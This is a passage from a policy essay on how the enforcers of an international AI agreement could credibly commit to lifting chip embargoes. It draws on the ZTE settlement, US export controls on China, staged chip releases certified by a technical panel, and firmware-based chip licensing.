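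BIS approved a new settlement on 8 June. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) put the penalty at $1.761 billion, which included $361 million that ZTE had already paid. ZTE had to pay another $1 billion and place $400 million in escrow at an American bank, where BIS could claim it if ZTE broke the terms within ten years. It also had to replace its board and senior managers. A team of monitors would watch its compliance for ten years. BIS would choose the monitors, and they would answer to BIS, according to AJOT's *ZTE Board, Management Changes and Strictest BIS Compliance Requirements Ever*. The settlement also included a new ten-year ban, suspended as before.

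Only the two payments were conditions for lifting the ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) records that ZTE had made both, and BIS ended the ban on 13 July, 35 days after the settlement. A bank can confirm a payment as easily as the UN could confirm that the Lockerbie suspects had landed, so there was little to dispute. The probation was much less clear-cut, because BIS could decide for itself whether ZTE had broken the terms, and then take the escrow money, restore the ban or both.

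Congress nearly undid the settlement. Senators from both parties proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would restore the penalties if the president lifted them, according to *Van Hollen Announces Bipartisan ZTE Amendment on Defense Bill*, from the Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen. The Senate passed the bill with the amendment in June, but the House version did not include it, according to Good Morning America's *Senate votes overwhelmingly to reverse White House deal with Chinese telecom ZTE*. Negotiators from the two chambers dropped the amendment in July. If they had kept it, ZTE could have paid $1 billion, met every condition for relief and still faced the ban again.

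The senators reasonably complained that ZTE had broken one settlement by lying about it and that money did not address their national security concerns. Another target would see that ZTE promptly got the relief BIS had promised. But the offer came from a president who wanted something from China, which suggests that a violator with a powerful patron may escape the penalty. In the compliance condition, the case lowers both r and t.

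### Controls that serve rivalry as well

BIS said the H200 rule was meant to maintain American "technological superiority". In September 2026, Trump put the American lead over China at a year or more and said, "I'm not looking to open it up." If China complied with an AI agreement, that would remove one reason for denying it chips, but the United States would still want to protect its lead. The AI demands would be entangled with Washington's other demands even if nobody had written the others down.

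Doubt that the penalty will end can greatly affect the target's decision. In the earlier example, the penalty costs the target 100 and complying costs it 45. If the target thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the sender would keep denying it chips for reasons of rivalry, however well it complied, then complying would save it only 40 on average, even if the penalty were certain to follow defiance. That is less than the 45 that complying costs, so the target would defy however credible the threat was. A milder penalty that served no other purpose might work better. If it cost the target 60 and had a 90 percent chance of continuing after defiance but a 10 percent chance after compliance, complying would save 48 on average, and the target would comply.

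Existing chip controls also weaken the threat. A state that already can't buy the best chips loses less when an agreement's enforcers ban them, so the penalty should worry China less than it would a country that can buy them freely. And if the enforcers lifted only the penalties they had added, China would still face the earlier controls.

Sellers' interests should help the target, since Nvidia lobbied hard for the H200 sales and the US government took a share. But chip companies have less reason to press for relief when they can sell everything they make. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule of 16 November might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because there was so much unmet demand elsewhere. She had a reason to reassure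 investors, but if she was right, the company had little to lose from a long embargo.

### Several suppliers

A full embargo on AI chips would need the cooperation of several governments. American companies design most of the leading chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and a Dutch company builds the most advanced chipmaking machines. If two countries sell similar products, either can break the embargo by selling to the target. But when the target needs something different from each country, any one of them can keep the penalty going after the others have stopped, just as a single government can when ending sanctions requires unanimity.

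Some coordination on imposing restrictions already exists. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on the security of AI supply chains. According to VOA, they promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. Taiwan and the Netherlands did not sign it.

Singapore did sign the declaration, which the State Department announced on 15 November. A day later the new American rule required licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, except those for companies headquartered in the United States, on the ground that chips there were likely to end up elsewhere. The rule was a precaution against smuggling and involved no accusation against Singapore's government. Still, it suggests that joining the sender's side does not protect a state from the sender's controls, and any state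 weighing an AI agreement would notice that.

Different parts of the US government can act separately, so a target may face what look like several suppliers within the United States. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule that BIS issued on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* attributes the latest curbs to divisions within the administration. Congress can intervene too. Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* reports that a House committee published the H200 approvals under a law that lets it release such data in the national interest. The opposition had also just won both chambers. An economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thought this left Trump less able to deliver what he had promised China.

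### Time the target cannot get back

A sender can return a target's money by unfreezing its bank account, but resuming chip sales cannot return the months in which the target trained no new models while its rivals did. Trump suggested in November 2026 that China might be allowed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. If the best available chips doubled in performance every two years, a state that got them after a two-year wait would have chips with half the performance of those its rivals were buying.

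Past losses should not affect a target's decision to comply, since it has suffered them either way. But if falling behind is hard to reverse, lifting the embargo is worth less to the target the longer it has lasted, which weakens the reason to comply. Chip denial would then be most persuasive as a threat or in its first months. A wrongful penalty would also do damage that no later ruling could repair, so states have good reason to ask for a fair hearing before they accept that risk.

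The target will also adapt. Chinese companies worked harder on their own chips after 2022, and Beijing has restricted H200 imports partly to give those companies customers. Beijing reportedly also worries that the H200s have hidden vulnerabilities, because they must pass through the United States before export. A target may therefore distrust the chips even if it believes that the sender will deliver them, a problem that hardly arises with oil sales or bank deposits.

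### What the sender cannot check

The sender also has reason to doubt that the target has given up a forbidden AI model. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it in hours onto drives that fit in a bag. A state could delete the model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. Its researchers would also remember how they built it and could probably build the next one faster.

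Suppose the sender thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the target has kept a copy of a model it agreed to delete. If an inspection would find a hidden copy nine times in ten, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4 percent. If it would find one only two times in ten, which seems more realistic for a computer file, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 26 percent. Inspectors in Iran could weigh the uranium and seal the centrifuges, but the sender learns little from finding no copy of a deleted model, and an honest target has almost no way to prove that it complied.

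Lifting the penalty may add to the danger, because a hidden model is of limited use without enough chips to run it, and relief would supply those chips. Even a sender that intended to keep its word could therefore have a sound reason to delay. The target would see only that it had deleted the model and the embargo had not ended.

Old models matter less as better ones appear, so for some violations the sender's worry should fade within a few years. It would fade more slowly if the model could help someone build a biological weapon, since that help might be just as dangerous a decade later. The sender could reasonably demand that a target stop a training run or hand over chips, which inspectors can count, but the target could never show that it had forgotten what it learned.

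## How enforcers of an AI agreement could commit to lifting penalties

Researchers who design AI agreements have written far more about catching violations than about how to respond to them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare the checks, such as chip tracking and on-site inspection, in eight proposals, but do not cover penalties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also sets enforcement aside. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a graduated response, in which serious or repeated violations could lead to export controls and loss of access to shared, supervised computing.

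### Relief in published proposals

The most detailed terms for ending any kind of enforcement are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans AI training above a set size. An Executive Council, with those two countries as its first members, would decide whether a state had broken the agreement. Article XI lets the Council demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or, as a last resort, recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes.

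Under Article XII, a state that takes a Protective Action must publish its conditions for stopping and commit to stop once the target meets them. It must end the action "without delay" if the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased, if the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips, or if the acting state decides that the threat has passed. Article XI contains no such terms for sanctions, so a state facing an air strike would have a clearer written assurance than a state facing a chip embargo.

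Scher and colleagues say they spelled out the rules on force partly to prevent its misuse, which may be why they gave sanctions less attention. Copying the Article XII terms into Article XI would be an easy improvement. But the Council would still decide whether a violation had occurred, and the United States, the country most likely to impose chip penalties, would be a member.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, discusses the related question of when members should relax the limits on AI, rather than the penalties. Finke notes that this "has received little attention" and finds that none of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties the paper surveys sets exact criteria for ending the whole agreement. The paper recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree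 on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

Finke grades possible conditions partly on accuracy (whether meeting the condition shows that the danger has fallen) and verifiability (whether everybody can tell that the condition has been met). A fixed time limit scores high on verifiability and low on accuracy. Conditions for lifting a penalty involve the same trade-off. Requiring that the state no longer be a threat would be accurate but nearly impossible to verify. It is easy to check whether the state has switched off 5,000 specified chips, but it might still have a hidden copy of its model.

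*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) comes closest to describing how a violator could return to good standing. It suggests that a state caught with a secret data centre could temporarily accept more transparency and more intrusive inspections to make up for the mistrust it had caused. This gives the violator something to offer, but it doesn't commit the enforcers to anything in return.

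### A procedure assembled from the sanctions cases

The following procedure combines mechanisms from the sanctions cases. None of these proposals contains it, nobody has negotiated or tested it, and its numbers are only illustrative.

The agreement would first need its own list of penalties, separate from all other export controls. The list would name each penalty, the violation it punishes and the level of chip supply the target would return to if it complied. Like the parties to the Iran deal, the supplier states would also promise not to restore a listed penalty under another justification.

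This works only if the target had a supply of chips to lose. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, members may generally buy AI chips from one another, while sales to outsiders face a presumption of denial. Membership would therefore give a state access that it could lose and regain. Giving China that access, however, would require the United States to lift many of its existing controls before any violation had occurred, which may be the hardest part of the procedure to agree on.

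The conditions for lifting each penalty would be in writing, and they would cover only things that inspectors can count, seal or watch. Nobody could add a condition after the penalty began. If the supplier states found a second violation during the inspections, they would have to open a separate case with its own penalty.

A panel of five technical judges, none from the target or a supplier state, would certify compliance. It would decide by majority within a deadline, and a penalty could return only if the panel confirmed a new violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that verification is essential for timely and effective enforcement, and the evidence it produces could also determine when relief is due. The United States and China would probably not agree to ignore their own intelligence, and the draft by Scher and colleagues lets each run its own verification.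 Under the panel procedure, they could submit their evidence and briefly halt a release because of it, but they could not overrule the panel.

Penalties would expire every 90 days unless three of the five supplier states voted to renew them. Once the panel had certified compliance, the states could no longer renew them. Each supplier would also issue its export licences at the start, to take effect when the panel certified the relevant stage, much as the American waivers for Iran took effect only after the inspectors had reported. No supplier's licence would depend on another supplier going first.

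During the embargo, the suppliers would keep making the chips the target would normally have bought and send them to a guarded warehouse in a country outside the dispute. The suppliers' governments would pay for the chips and recover the money from the target on delivery. If the target never complied, the governments could sell the chips to somebody else.

Chips held in storage lose value as better ones are released. If the best available chips double in performance every two years, a chip that was among the best when it was stored will, nine months later, have about 77 percent of the performance of the best chips on sale. The host country could reduce the waste by installing some of the chips and letting the target use them remotely.

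The last element is a limited right to re-impose penalties. A supplier state that suspected a listed violation could halt the next release immediately, but only for 30 days. If the panel confirmed the violation, a proportionate penalty would return. Otherwise the release would go ahead without another vote.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between the United States and China, offers one way to judge whether 30 days is too long when AI develops so quickly. It finds that an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if a state that broke out would need a lead of at least 6.89 months to gain a decisive advantage. A 30-day review would use up about a seventh of that time. The 6.89-month figure comes from a model, and a review that began late would leave less time.

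### A case in four stages

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A member secretly trains a model using five times that many operations, roughly what they report for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. With 5,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run takes 29 days.

The state normally imports 4,000 advanced chips a month. When the panel confirms the violation, the suppliers stop deliveries and start filling the store. Thirty days later, the state stops using the model and admits inspectors. The timetable below starts on that day.

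| Stage | Who acts | What inspectors check | What the target gets | In a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (day 30) | The target seals the 5,000 chips it used. The host country installs 1,000 chips from the store. | The seals and the site's power use | Remote use of the 1,000 chips | The panel visits the site and rules within 14 days. |
| 2 (day 90) | The target hands over its purchase records and training logs. | Whether the records match the chips they count, and whether rerunning parts of the training reproduces the logs | 4,000 chips, at a site with permanent inspectors | The target has 30 days to account for any missing chips, and then the panel rules. |
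| 3 (day 180) | The target deletes every copy of the model it has declared and opens suspected sites. | The declared drives, up to ten other sites, and interviews with staff | 12,000 more chips, at monitored sites | A supplier may ask for further sites once, and the panel decides whether to visit them. |
| 4 (day 270) | The suppliers restart deliveries and terminate the penalties. | Whether the target has gone 90 days without a new violation | The last 24,000 chips, its own 5,000 chips and normal supply | A supplier may halt the release for 30 days while the panel reviews the evidence. |

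The releases start small because many chips can break the limit again very quickly. At the same speed as before, 1,000 chips would need 29 days to pass 10²⁴ operations. The 4,000 chips delivered at stage two would need a week, the 16,000 delivered by stage three less than two days, and all 40,000 about 17 hours. Monthly inspections could police the first stage, but the later releases are safe only if people or instruments watch the chips continuously.

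By the end of stage three, the target has deleted its declared copies but received only 40 percent of the withheld chips. The target would have good reason to refuse these terms if the sender held the rest. But the remaining chips are already in a third country with their export licences, and only a finding by the panel can keep them there for more than another 30 days.

### Four ways the procedure could fail

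The inspectors can confirm that the target deleted the model copies it declared, but, as the earlier example showed, finding no others is weak evidence that none exist. The procedure therefore relies mainly on counting chips, since a hidden model is of limited use without them. It releases chips only to monitored sites, so lifting the penalties should add little to what a secret project can do.

Chip counts also have gaps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Smaller known companies own some of the rest, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Satellites reliably detect data centres using more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site with 5,000 chips could exceed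 the limit in six days.

The agreement could give the target a reason to reveal a hidden copy by promising no extra penalty for any copy it declares before stage three. A copy discovered later would count as a new violation. The draft by Scher and colleagues also offers asylum to people who report violations, which would make a copy harder to hide. But if the model could help someone build a biological weapon, even a few chips might be enough to use it for that. The sender would then have to choose between accepting some risk and never lifting the penalty. Permanent monitoring would be better than a permanent embargo, which wouldn't find the copy either.

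If one supplier refused to resume deliveries after the panel certified compliance, it still could not withhold the chips already in the store, which amount to ten months of normal supply. Future supply is less secure, because the other suppliers may have no substitute for what this one makes. Each supplier could deposit money at the start and forfeit it to the target if it refused without a finding from the panel. The money would cover some of the target's loss but would not replace the missing chips.

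The United States might also try to stop the host country from releasing the chips. Its rule of November 2026 already covers data centres anywhere in the world. The American export licence should therefore become irrevocable when the chips enter the store. The United States could still threaten the host with other penalties, so the host should be one of the few countries that neither side can easily coerce.

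A new government in the sender state could do more damage. If violations are equally likely at any point in a four-year presidential term, about one in five of these ten-month processes would still be under way at the next inauguration. The new president could not recover the chips already delivered, and would need the support of two other supplier states to renew the penalties. But he could ban future sales under ordinary export-control law. The separate list would make it clear that he was breaking a promise to a state that had complied, but Iran had equally clear evidence in 2018 and the United States reimposed sanctions anyway.

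Finke recommends a four-month notice period for leaving the agreement, chosen so that members could respond if an outsider acquired enough chips to compete with them. Under that rule, a supplier could give notice at stage two and leave before stage four. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months' notice, which is long enough for the whole timetable to finish.

The inspectors may also often fail to reach a finding. If each stage had a 30 percent chance of an inconclusive result, only 24 percent of honest targets would get through all four stages without one. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, chips must stay off whenever inspectors cannot be sure how their owner is using them. That is cautious, but an honest target would have to keep those chips off until the inspectors' methods were good enough.

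A fairer rule would depend on why the panel made no finding. If the target had blocked access or destroyed records, the penalty would continue. If it had provided everything the panel asked for, it could use the chips due at that stage remotely, while they stayed in the host country, until the panel could decide. The target would gain something from cooperating, and the host could disconnect it within minutes. However, the target would have to trust the host with its data, which rules out most military uses and some commercial ones.

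### Whether assured relief makes violations cheaper

In the worked case, the violator gets all its chips back a few months late, so a state that knew this in advance might decide that the violation was worth it.

The objection is right that reliable relief weakens deterrence when the embargo is the only penalty. Suppose a state expects to gain 30 from breaking the limit, even if it later has to give up the model, and has a 60 percent chance of being caught. If it would comply as soon as it was caught and lose 20 from the delay in its chip supply, its expected loss is only 12, so it breaks the limit. An indefinite embargo that caused a loss of 100 would raise the expected loss to 60 and deter the state.

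If an embargo will last whatever the violator does, the violator has no reason to stop once it is caught. With AI, a state that keeps training may be much more dangerous than one that trained a single forbidden model and then stopped.

The agreement can deal with both problems by splitting the penalty into a fixed charge for the violation, which the state never gets back, and an embargo, which ends when the state complies. In the example, a fixed charge of 35 would raise the expected loss from violating to 33, just enough to deter. It would not affect the later decision to comply, because the state has lost the 35 either way. ZTE's settlement had both parts, but BIS made paying the fine a condition for lifting the ban. A government is harder to fine than a company, so every member should deposit the amount of the charge with a neutral bank when it joins.

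The charge is hard to set. States may refuse to join if the deposit is very large, especially if they fear that the panel will make mistakes. If the deposit is too small, a rich state may treat it as the price of cheating. The charge should rise with each violation, since a state that has already seen relief arrive on time has less to fear from a second embargo.

No realistic charge would deter a state that thought it could gain lasting dominance. Aarne and Petrie model the decision whether to defect, using invented values. If winning an AI race is worth 1.5 times as much to a state as keeping the agreement, and an uncontrolled race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the state should defect only if its chance of winning is above about 74 percent. If winning is worth twice as much, the threshold falls to about 56 percent. In their model, fast detection keeps a defector's chances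 of winning close to even. A fixed charge is useful against smaller violations, where a state hopes for a temporary commercial or military advantage.

### What licensing built into chips could automate

The chips themselves could carry out some of the procedure. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version. A regulator issues a licence, a small digital file that lets one chip run for a set number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace its work. The chip checks the regulator's signature, counts down the cycles and stops at zero until it receives another licence. It also keeps a record of old licences so that its owner cannot use one twice. Petrie's sample licence covers 10¹⁵ cycles, or a little under six days at two billion cycles a second.

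Other designs differ in what happens when a licence runs out and in who sets the allowance. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a chip without a licence may slow down instead of stopping. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or a treaty body set the allowance.

Petrie estimated that a software update could add licensing to some existing chips within a year, because Nvidia's H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. That version would be vulnerable to physical tampering, and more secure hardware would take two to four years.

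With licences, a penalty could expire or return on schedule without anyone starting or stopping shipments. The regulator could release computing power in stages by licensing more chips at each one. It could also restrict chips that the target already owned, which an embargo cannot do.

However, a delivered chip normally protects the target against reversal, and one that needs a new licence every six days would protect it little better than a rented chip. The regulator could reassure the target by giving it a stock of licences in advance. Five of Petrie's sample licences would keep a chip running for 29 days, close to the 30 days the panel has to review a complaint.

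Petrie is right to treat such stockpiling as a way to evade control. At stage four, the target's 40,000 chips could pass the training limit in 17 hours, so a month of licences would be far more than it needed to cheat. The regulator should give a stock of licences only to sites where inspectors can see what the chips are doing and cut the power.

The number of signatures a licence requires also affects how far the target can trust it. Petrie suggests that several regulators, or a fraction such as two-thirds of them, might have to sign. Aarne and Petrie consider a system in which a signature from any one of several major states is enough, so a chip stops only if they all refuse. The table uses the numbers from the earlier example of five governments, but replaces votes to continue sanctions with refusals to sign.

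| Signatures needed | Chance that chips stop after defiance (t) | Chance that they stop after compliance (r) | (t − r)S | t if one government is the target's friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | About 1 | 0.67 | 33 | About 1 |
| Any one | 0.77 | About 0 | 77 | 0.24 |
| Any three | About 1 | 0.06 | 94 | 0.99 |

Requiring three of the five governments to sign works best here, because no single government, whether reluctant or friendly, can decide the outcome. The advantage would shrink if three of them were close allies who always voted together, so the target should care as much about which states hold the keys as about how many must sign.

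The target would also have to trust the lock, which would openly let foreign governments switch off its chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each build a security processor, with the chip working only when both processors agree. The blocs could also design the whole system jointly and justify each choice to the other side. Either approach would take years of cooperation between governments that may not be on good terms.

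Petrie's licences control how long a chip runs, not what it does, so they cannot distinguish a hospital's work from a forbidden training run. Aarne and Petrie want chips that enforce more detailed rules, but they accept that whether a use is harmful often depends on what people do with the results. People would still have to judge whether a state had broken the agreement and whether it had done enough to regain its supply. Petrie does not say who should decide, but advises against chip manufacturers because they have a conflict of interest. A key holder can also stop a chip by refusing to sign for reasons unrelated to AI.
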